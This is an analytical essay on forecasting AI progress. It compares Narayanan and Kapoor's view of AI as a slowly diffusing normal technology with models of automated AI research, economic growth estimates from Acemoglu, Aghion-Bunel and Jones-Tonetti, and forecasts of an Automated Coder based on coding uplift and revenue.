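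Reorganisation is still a problem, though. Suppose a company takes ten days to agree a contract, two for drafting and eight for approvals. An AI that drafts instantly saves two days. To save more, the company has to change who approves what. It is like a factory with group drive, which had electric motors but kept its old layout. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of the work that were not holding it back, because earlier technologies had already captured much of the available gain.

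Safety and law may slow AI more than they slowed electric motors. Doctors face malpractice claims, and regulators must approve medical devices. The guide cites air traffic control as an institution that resists even obvious improvements, since it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects to the comparison with electricity, arguing that AI is far less knowable. If so, cautious organisations have another reason to adopt AI slowly.

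Despite these differences, there is a good case for expecting some delay, but little basis for predicting how many years it will last. A delay also wouldn't prove that AI is in the same class as electricity. As *ai is not normal technology* points out, a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one.

### Number of users and depth of use

People who think AI is spreading unusually fast tend to count users, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask how long people use it and what they use it for. The table compares use by the public with use inside AI companies. The company figures come from Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

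| Group | Number of users | Depth of use |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, August 2024 | 40% | 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours |
| ChatGPT users, nearly a year after the first "thinking" models | Hundreds of millions | Fewer than 1% used a thinking model on a given day |
| American doctors, 2024 | A majority | About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | One company | Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged |
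| OpenAI, November 2026 | The heaviest users among its researchers | Up to $23,000 a day on coding agents |

If 40% of workers used AI in 2024, the figures in the first row imply that those users spent an average of between half an hour and three and a half hours of a 40-hour week on it. Even so, generative AI reached twice as many American adults in two years as the personal computer did in three. But computers were expensive and chatbots were free or cheap, so Narayanan and Kapoor think AI might have spread more slowly than computers when measured by hours of use.

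They also criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. A year later it had apparently reached only 200 million, so its average monthly growth over that year was about a sixth of the initial rate. Most of the first users were trying it out of curiosity, and two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work.

The figure for thinking models supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case less than it seems to. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to use a thinking model, and use of these models increased dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly treat this as an example of the product work that adoption requires, but it also shows that a company can sometimes remove a delay that seemed to come from slow-changing human habits by changing its product.

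The public data are from 2024 and 2025, and AI has improved greatly since then. The evidence for 2026 is more anecdotal. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" after a few weeks away from work, and thinks the transformation could take a century. He says little about offices, but his account fits the older surveys.

### A company that automates its own research

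The central objection to using electricity as a guide to takeoff is that an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt AI. The objection is a good one because the causes of delay in the electricity case don't apply to such a company. It can use its own model before anyone else. Its managers can reorganise the research without consulting customers, and its staff already know how to use AI. It also has no equivalent of a steam plant to scrap, since its chips and code already exist to build AI.

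A leading AI company can add AI workers much faster than a factory owner could retrain people. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that nearly all of it will be AI.

The figures from Anthropic suggest that deep use of AI inside one company can affect the pace of progress while use elsewhere is still shallow. Salvaggio reports that METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance caused 80% of the recent acceleration there. On that estimate, if the pace of progress doubled, it would have risen by only a fifth without AI. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, cautions that Anthropic had an interest in appearing to accelerate because its stock-market listing was approaching. The estimate is still much better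 evidence about AI research than a survey of how many hours office workers spend with chatbots.

This objection doesn't affect most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because most of it concerns the use of AI outside the companies that build it. But their forecast that AI itself will progress slowly now depends on the premise that invention has to wait for adoption.

### Whether invention has to wait for adoption

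Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that they do not think self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because some of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI, and a better design cannot remove them. One such obstacle is a lack of information. Companies keep much valuable knowledge secret, and employees never write down much of the rest. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, and societies will not and should not let developers run as many of these as they like.

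They also suspect that AI researchers are unusually bad at finding new approaches. Narayanan's slides list "herding", the tendency of researchers to crowd into the same ideas, as what limits the speed of invention. If that is right, automating the existing research process might produce more work on the same ideas but no new ones.

They also expect AI to have little room to surpass the best humans at many important tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance limits how well anyone can do. *Lab vs. Life* extends this doubt to choosing directions for AI research, which would weaken models in which better research taste drives takeoff. However, a limit on forecasting elections is poor evidence of a limit on choosing experiments, and millions of AI systems that only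 matched excellent human researchers could still have a large effect.

The premise that AI systems must learn from real use is strong for driving and medicine. In other fields, companies are trying to get around this need by buying simulated workplaces. According to invertedpassion, an industry already worth $10 billion hires experts to design realistic tasks, such as planning a cross-border buyout, and to set the criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these tasks for training. However, a simulation includes only what its designer thought of, and Epic's sepsis tool failed under conditions that its internal tests had not reproduced. Simulated work can therefore reduce the need for real use but not remove it.

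The premise is weakest for AI research, because an AI company does this work in its own laboratory. Its researchers can use an agent, see where it fails, and train the next one on those failures without needing outside customers. An AI that learned to do research this way might know little about running a hospital, but it could still speed up AI research.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since tested AI on research directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, and the graders rejected both.

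Each agent abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. They also spent less than half of the $3,000, although they had hours left and their papers had not met their own standard for success.

The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Repeating one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but companies had released stronger models than either by the end of 2026. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a similar gap on a task with a clear score. Recent models tried to discover a training technique as good as one in a paper they had never seen, and the best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain.

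Both results are good evidence that AI could not yet run whole research projects, but much weaker evidence for the diffusion argument. The agents failed because they judged their own work badly and did not abandon approaches that weren't working, and nothing in either test suggests that AI must spread through the economy before companies can fix these problems. The results are also consistent with the acceleration METR estimated, since an agent that does only the engineering can still save researchers a lot of time.

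*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) takes a middle position, accepting that self-improvement inside AI companies is real but denying that it leads to a fast takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff altogether, so they see no need to describe what would follow it. But a slow spread through the economy does not support that rejection, because whether takeoff is fast depends on how far research can go without new information from outside, and on the returns to research and shortages of experiments that the takeoff models try to estimate. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes both of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that advanced AI would spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress.

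### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. It lists eleven points of agreement. The most important ones are about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply.

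All five agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, spreading gradually as industries came to trust it. They expected that automating one part of AI research would speed up the whole only moderately, because some other part would then hold it back. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, its effects would not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* side added that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier. So both sides accept electricity as a guide to weaker AI, but they disagree about whether strong AGI can emerge from a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it will take a feedback loop with the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

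The two sides expected much the same of the next few years. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would not be discovering new science independently by early 2029. AI's recent proofs in mathematics have put the last prediction in doubt.

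They agreed that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and that outside auditors should regularly evaluate the most advanced models. They also agreed that spreading AI through the economy is generally good and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such an explosion will happen, but they signed a call for governments to watch for one.

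Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had by then moved their median dates for strong AGI later, to 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again, and its forecasters now think AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor's research priorities have changed more than their predictions. In 2025, they wrote that they hardly discussed self-improvement because external obstacles would prevent it from producing superintelligence, though they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on its agenda. They expect AI's capabilities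 to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes.

In drug development, for example, AI may find candidate drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Such delays are now treated as something to study and shorten, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations or reforming the regulators. If these efforts succeed, the decades that electricity took to spread will be a worse guide to AI.

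## Economic models that predict modest or bottlenecked growth

Slow adoption is only one reason to expect modest growth from AI. Even if every firm adopted AI as soon as it was profitable, the savings might affect only a small part of the economy, and the work people still had to do might limit overall growth. Economists have modeled both problems.

The best-known estimate of the savings comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he calculates that AI will raise *total factor productivity* (TFP) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. TFP is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital.

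### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem, under which the productivity gain equals the affected tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 10%, the economy can produce 0.2% more with the same resources. The theorem is exact only for small improvements.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, split Acemoglu's calculation into four factors:

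0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

Tasks that AI could help with make up 19.9% of GDP. Firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23% of these tasks, or 4.6% of GDP. AI saves 27% of labor costs on these tasks, and labor is 57% of their total cost, which therefore falls by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The published figure of 0.66% implies a cost saving of a little over 14%.

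GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP, because higher productivity also encourages investment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports Acemoglu's estimate that GDP would rise by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

### Where the inputs come from

The 19.9% comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks a language model could make much quicker. The figure includes tasks that AI would only help with as well as tasks it would take over.

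The 23% comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, in which Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a different technology, computer vision, because its costs were better understood. They identified 414 visual tasks in American businesses, such as checking that a tray holds the right items, and asked people who knew the work how accurate a machine would have to be. They then compared the cost of building and running such a machine with the wages it would save.

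Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients by eye takes about 6% of their time, so automating it would save about $14,000 a year. They assume that a complete system costs $1,765,000 to set up and $242,840 a year to maintain, so the bakery is better off continuing to check by eye. Across all firms, 23% of pay for visual tasks went to work that was worth automating, and visual tasks account for only 1.6% of American pay.

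Acemoglu stretches this number in two ways. First, he applies it to language models. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that vision and language models are similar enough to have similar economic effects. Second, he treats it as the share that will be profitable within ten years, although Svanberg and colleagues calculated it using costs at the time. This second change is harder to defend, because their simulations show the share rising as systems get cheaper.

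The 23% estimate is also based on each firm building its own system. If a single system did each task for the whole country, tasks accounting for 88% of the pay for visual work would be worth automating, and putting 0.88 into Acemoglu's formula raises his result from 0.7% to 2.7%. A chatbot that one company sells to millions of customers looks more like this case than like the bakery. Svanberg and colleagues accept that language carries over between jobs better than vision does, but they expect many firms to need customized versions and doubt that one supplier could sign up most of a market.

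In a newer study, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. This is often the cheapest choice, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first. They found that only about 11% of the pay for visual tasks was worth automating when each firm acted alone, though the share rose sharply when firms could share a system. Using 11% in Acemoglu's formula gives 0.3%. The result therefore depends more on how widely companies can sell one system than on how recent the study is.

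The 27% saving is the average of two early chatbot trials. Noy and Zhang found a 40% gain from using ChatGPT on professional tasks, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 14% gain from an assistant that suggested replies to customer-service staff. Aghion and Bunel point out that the customer-service gain was 14% only in the first month and later settled at about 25%.

Both trials measured how much a chatbot helped a person, whereas companies now also use agents that do whole tasks. But changing only the savings estimate taken from the trials would not change Acemoglu's conclusion. The affected tasks make up 4.6% of the economy, so even if AI removed their entire labor cost, the gain would be only 2.6% over ten years. Acemoglu suspected that even his estimate was too high, since the trials used tasks that are easy to learn.

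### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula and chose their own inputs from the same research literature:

| Input | Acemoglu | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 19.9% | 18.5% | 60% | 68% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving in labor cost | 27% | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
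| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** | **12.4%** |

Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is nearly ten times Acemoglu's, and the biggest reason is that they raise exposure to AI from 19.9% to 60%. The 60% comes from a study of which human abilities AI could affect, not which tasks it could speed up. It is also a share of tasks, and they assume that the share of GDP is similar. With Acemoglu's 19.9%, their other changes would have given 2.3% over ten years.

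Svanberg and colleagues' central simulations, which rely on a 22% annual fall in the cost of computing, suggest that about half of exposed work would be worth automating within ten years. But the simulations apply that fall to the cost of the whole system, and most of the bakery's cost would be for engineers. They found that cheaper computing alone made little difference. Engineering may be getting cheaper too, now that AI writes much of the code at AI companies, but nobody had that evidence in 2024.

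Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate directly from history. In Europe, output per hour grew by 1.8% a year between 1899 and 1913 and by 3.1% between 1921 and 1932, as factories benefited from electricity. In the United States, it grew by 1.4% a year between 1984 and 1995 and by 2.2% between 1996 and 2007, as information technology spread. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth based on the first comparison, or 0.8 based on the second. After ten years, output per hour would be about 14% or 8% higher than without AI.

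These figures are 12 to 20 times Acemoglu's, but the two are not strictly comparable, because output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, an effect that TFP excludes. The comparison also attributes the whole acceleration to one technology, although factory electrification in America coincided with other causes of growth. In both cases growth later fell below its starting rate, to 1.4% in Europe and 1.0% in the United States. Aghion and Bunel expect AI's boost to be temporary as well.

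According to MS2Discovery's *AI as an innovation*, the economist Jonathan Haskel and his colleagues based their forecast on recent trends in investment in software, research and data. They estimate that AI will raise annual productivity growth by up to one percentage point in the United States, but only about 0.3 points in Europe.

### Bottlenecks

Acemoglu's formula adds up the cost savings from each task. Bottleneck models include how tasks depend on one another, so slow tasks can limit the gains from speeding up others. For example, a builder who gets architectural drawings instantly still has to wait for the electrician.

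In the simplest version, output requires every task in fixed proportions, and people can move freely between tasks. Suppose 100 people are spread evenly over 100 tasks. If AI takes over 90 of the tasks at no cost, the same 100 people can work on the other ten, with ten people on each instead of one, so output rises tenfold. This is the factor 1/(1 − *f*) from Kwa's model, where *f* is the share of tasks automated. Most of the gain comes from the last tasks automated. Automating the first 50 only doubles output, while going from 90 to 99 multiplies it by ten.

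The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a more general formula. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe how easily one task can make up for another with the elasticity of substitution σ, which Whitfill and Wu applied to compute and research labor. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs, output is multiplied by

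(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

If tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP become infinitely productive, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one half, GDP is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes the gains much smaller. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1% with σ at 0.3, or by about 2% with σ at one half. They also consider AI that is infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they value at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, that would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

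This second result is surprisingly low partly because the formula holds the output of all other tasks constant, which in effect assumes that the office workers whom AI replaces do no other work. If they could all move to the remaining tasks, as in the simplest version, the gain would be multiplied by a further 1/(1 − *s*). The table shows the size of this effect in an economy where all tasks cost the same and people did all of them before AI arrived.

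| Share automated | Fixed proportions, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers do not move | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

The true value over a few years probably lies between the last two columns, since an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician. Jones and Tonetti's full simulations let labor move, so their forecasts for later decades do not depend on this simplification.

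Reasonable evidence suggests that σ is below 1. Studies of how easily firms replace labor with capital mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and in this model those values are upper limits for σ. Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of income that goes to computers, which has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, that share would have risen. Jones makes the same point about individual workers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A worker has 100 million times as many transistors on the desk as in the 1970s but is not 100 million times as productive.

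### What Jones and Tonetti infer from past automation

Jones and Tonetti's reference domain is the automation of American business since 1950. They begin by arguing that a firm gains from automating a task only after the switch, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. The firm switches when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first.

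By one estimate, machines in the private business sector improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. At constant wages and equipment costs, a machine that costs as much as a worker today would be about 30% cheaper than the worker after ten years. Acemoglu's method uses savings measured soon after people started using chatbots, so it would miss most of the savings on a task if AI follows the earlier pattern.

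Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had never automated any task that people still did in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but the tasks left to people would have held output back. Jones and Tonetti find that this would have eliminated at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. Actual TFP growth averaged 1.2% a year, nearly twice the total that Acemoglu predicts AI will add over a decade.

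The weak point in Jones and Tonetti's work is their measure of how many tasks firms had automated. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. For private business, the share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which implies that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the machines' estimated advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and the results preliminary. In February 2026, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* summarized their answer as around half of past growth.

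They project future growth under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the first, machines everywhere keep improving at the rate they have in private business as a whole. In the second, they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where machines outpaced people by 9.5 points a year.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
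| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Strength of feedback (growth explodes above 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

Growth speeds up in both the slower and faster cases because automation produces more ideas, and new ideas make more automation possible. In the slower case, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. In the faster case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the result shows that growth in the model has no limit once people are no longer needed.

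The last row of the table plays the same role as the returns to research in models of a software explosion. Jones and Tonetti calculate it roughly by dividing the automation rate by 1 − σ, adding the 0.5% a year by which people improve, and dividing the total by initial output growth of 3%. For private business, they estimate an automation rate of 1.7%, and a rate of 1.75% would bring the result to the threshold of 1. The likely error in ChatGPT's answers is far larger than this gap, so the slow case could fall on the other side of the threshold, and the data do not establish which side the economy is on. Crossing the threshold would not make growth suddenly take off, since the acceleration is very gradual near 1.

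The choice between the two columns, which is a choice of reference domain, makes much more difference. We cannot tell from past automation whether AI will spread through the economy like machinery in general or improve every task as quickly as chips improved. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect a mixture.

### Replies from people who expect faster growth

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to bottlenecks, which economists treat as a serious limit on growth. But people who expect faster growth can accept that bottlenecks exist and still dispute the models' inputs, what the models leave out, and how long the last human tasks will still need people.

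The objection about inputs is strongest against Acemoglu. His figures for exposure and cost savings both describe the chatbots of 2023, which could do far less than the agents OpenAI now uses for research. This is a good reason to reject his 0.66% estimate as a ceiling, but it isn't enough to calculate a new one. The formula also requires the share of the whole economy that is worth automating, and there is little recent evidence on that.

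Another objection is that Acemoglu leaves out new tasks. His estimate covers automation and help with existing work, but earlier technologies also created new products and occupations. Acemoglu answers that nobody yet knows what the new tasks for people would be. Jones and Tonetti represent new technology as better ways of doing old tasks because, if every task is essential, an additional one is another possible bottleneck and could lower output. In a model where people value variety, new tasks would be more beneficial.

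Omitting research matters more. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their estimates exclude AI's effect on the production of ideas. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, call that effect a crucial open question. They contrast inventions such as the light bulb, which raised productivity once, with the microscope, which helped people make further discoveries. If AI adds 0.7 percentage points a year to growth for ten years and the boost then ends, productivity stays about 7% higher than it would have been without AI. If the boost continues, productivity is 23% higher after thirty years and the gap is still growing.

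Jones and Tonetti do include research, but their researchers use the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so research is automated at the same pace as everything else. Their model therefore leaves out the case on which most forecasts of a fast takeoff depend, in which an AI company automates its own work years before hospitals automate nursing. Adding such a company would not necessarily produce an explosion, since a shortage of computing power for experiments might hold the company back, but its progress would no longer be tied to automation in the wider economy.

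The last reply is that bottlenecks disappear if AI and robots can do every task. Jones and Tonetti agree, and growth explodes in the version of their model where this happens. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. They suggest that people may keep doing some work for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building. In the slower case, the versions with and without tasks that always need people look the same for about 75 years, so economic statistics would not show early on which version is right.

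The remaining disagreement is mostly about speed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of the paper whose fastest case had growth reaching 13% by 2040. The post predicts at least 30% by then, because its author expects automation earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

### Why the models give no date for an AI ability

Acemoglu's formula contains no measure of time. He assumes firms will take ten years to make the savings, and he treats what AI can do as an input. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI will match the best researchers in 2028 or 2060 could both use the formula, with different values for exposure and savings.

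Jones and Tonetti's model predicts when income and growth will reach particular levels. It bases these dates on the pace at which businesses have automated tasks since 1950, and it contains no benchmark scores, training compute or time horizons. GATE is also an economic model, but it includes an estimate of the compute needed for full automation, so it can forecast when AI will reach that level.

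A forecast of low economic growth is weak evidence against an early date for a superhuman coder. If AI took over all programming in 2027 but electricians, nurses and builders worked as before, GDP might hardly change that year. Growth of 30% a year would be stronger evidence about what AI can do, because it would be hard to explain unless machines had taken over most physical work as well as most office work.

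## What happens to a forecast when its reference domain is replaced

A forecaster can test how much a reference domain matters by replacing it and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The AI Futures Project came close to doing this in August 2026. It had forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons, and it added coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue as alternatives. Lifland and colleagues explained that nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People who disagreed about superexponential growth also got very different dates from the same measurements.

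### Coding uplift instead of time horizon

The simplest version of the uplift method has three inputs: today's uplift, the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and the doubling time of uplift minus one. Subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution, since an engineer with a useless AI has an uplift of 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, 20 at arrival, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

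Estimates of today's uplift differ widely. The table treats each one as the value in August 2026 and keeps Kokotajlo's other two inputs.

| Uplift today | Basis | Months to 20-fold | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low estimate from METR's later trial | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High estimate from the same trial | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.7 | Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate, for all AI research labor | 24 | August 2028 |
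| 2 | Kokotajlo | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 | September 2027 |

In the full AI Futures Model, the part that combines human and AI programmers has three adjustable settings. Today's uplift fixes one, another describes how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the third is the capability at which AI can do all the coding. The forecasters can set the third directly by extrapolating time horizon or revenue, or infer it from how fast uplift is growing now. Switching between these measures changes only that setting and leaves the model's assumptions about compute, staff and research as they were.

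### What the trials and surveys measured

METR has measured uplift in randomized trials. In early 2025, it had experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is an uplift of 0.84. Uplift minus one was therefore negative, and repeated doubling cannot turn a negative number into 19, so the simple model cannot describe these developers until AI starts to help them.

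A second trial began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls its signal unreliable. Developers who thought AI was useful were less willing to take part because they would have to work without it on some tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, and METR could not measure how long they spent on each task. METR thinks the estimates of 1.04 and 1.2, which come from this trial, are too low. It also thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much more.

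Anthropic's staff surveys give much higher figures. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 with a model released in September 2025 to 4 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold in those seven months, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview's capability was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

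Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo answers that a constant bias does not affect the doubling time. If staff reported three times the true value of uplift minus one in both surveys, the true value still grew twelvefold between them. The starting value would be too high, but correcting it would make the forecast date later by only 1.6 doublings, or eight months.

The answer works only if the two surveys are comparable, which is doubtful. The September figure is a median among staff chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, whereas the April figure is a geometric mean. wunan, a forum user, quotes an Anthropic system card in which power users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. On those answers, uplift minus one is more than twice as large with the mean as with the median, so a change of statistic could account for part of the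 growth between September and April.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk. Its criticisms included the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them. METR's own research had already found that people answer such questions inaccurately. In its 2025 trial, developers believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

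It is also unclear what people mean when they report an uplift of ten. Cotra uses it to mean that a researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is worth much more than nine extra colleagues, who would duplicate some of each other's work. If ten times the staff makes progress only about three times as fast, a survey answer of ten could mean a speedup of either ten or about three. The forecast arrival of the Automated Coder differs by ten months between these two readings.

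By November 2026, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12. At face value, this is less than one doubling short of 20, which would put the arrival of the Automated Coder around March 2027. But these reports cover research labor as a whole, and no one has checked whether a company whose staff report an uplift of 20 would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

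Kwa tried to avoid relying on self-reports by inferring uplift from how much code Anthropic produces. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even infinitely fast coding could then only double the amount of code, because the other work would take up all their time. If the amount of code has more than doubled, AI must be speeding up the other work too. A commenter objected that when code is easy to produce, people write more of it for each idea and find good ideas about as often as before. This seems right, because researchers who test many more weak ideas write much more code without making much more progress.

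### Revenue instead of uplift

For the revenue method, AI Futures Project forecasters fitted the leading company's annualized revenue against the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implied tenfold revenue growth each year, but they expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold instead. They then guessed how much the leading company would be earning when the Automated Coder arrived.

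Suppose the threshold is earning $1 trillion a year, starting from $50 billion. Reaching it takes 16 months at tenfold annual growth and 22 months at fivefold growth. If the right threshold is ten times higher, the date is 12 to 17 months later.

The growth rate also depends on which company the forecaster studies. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. When a small company grows faster than a large one, their combined growth rate rises even if neither company's own rate does. At OpenAI's rate, revenue would take about 29 months to grow from $50 billion to $1 trillion, more than a year longer than at Anthropic's.

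Revenue could also stall while AI kept improving. For example, the leading company could release better models over two months while its revenue stayed flat. Ordinary progress over that period should have raised revenue by almost half under the fitted relation, or by about a third under the forecasters' slower assumption.

Two months would be too short to establish a new trend, but a longer pause would cast doubt on the relation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update pointed out that capability can rise without limit while competition holds revenue down. The forecasters list other causes the relation leaves out, including the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers and the profit it makes on that service.

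### A model without time horizon

Kwa built his model, which METR published in February 2026, partly because he thought time horizon was too poorly defined to support a forecast. Its main equation extends the one that economists use for research in general:

yearly gain in *S* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

Here *S* is software efficiency, *L* the number of human researchers, *C* computing power and *f* the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labor and compute help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. A second equation makes *f* follow an S-curve as effective compute grows. Kwa assumed that going from half of all tasks to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

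The model cautiously assumes that AI never quite automates 100% of tasks, that plentiful AI labor on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another, and that capability does not grow superexponentially by itself. It also omits research taste. One less cautious assumption is that unlimited computing power can produce unlimited progress. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032, and by 2035 research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

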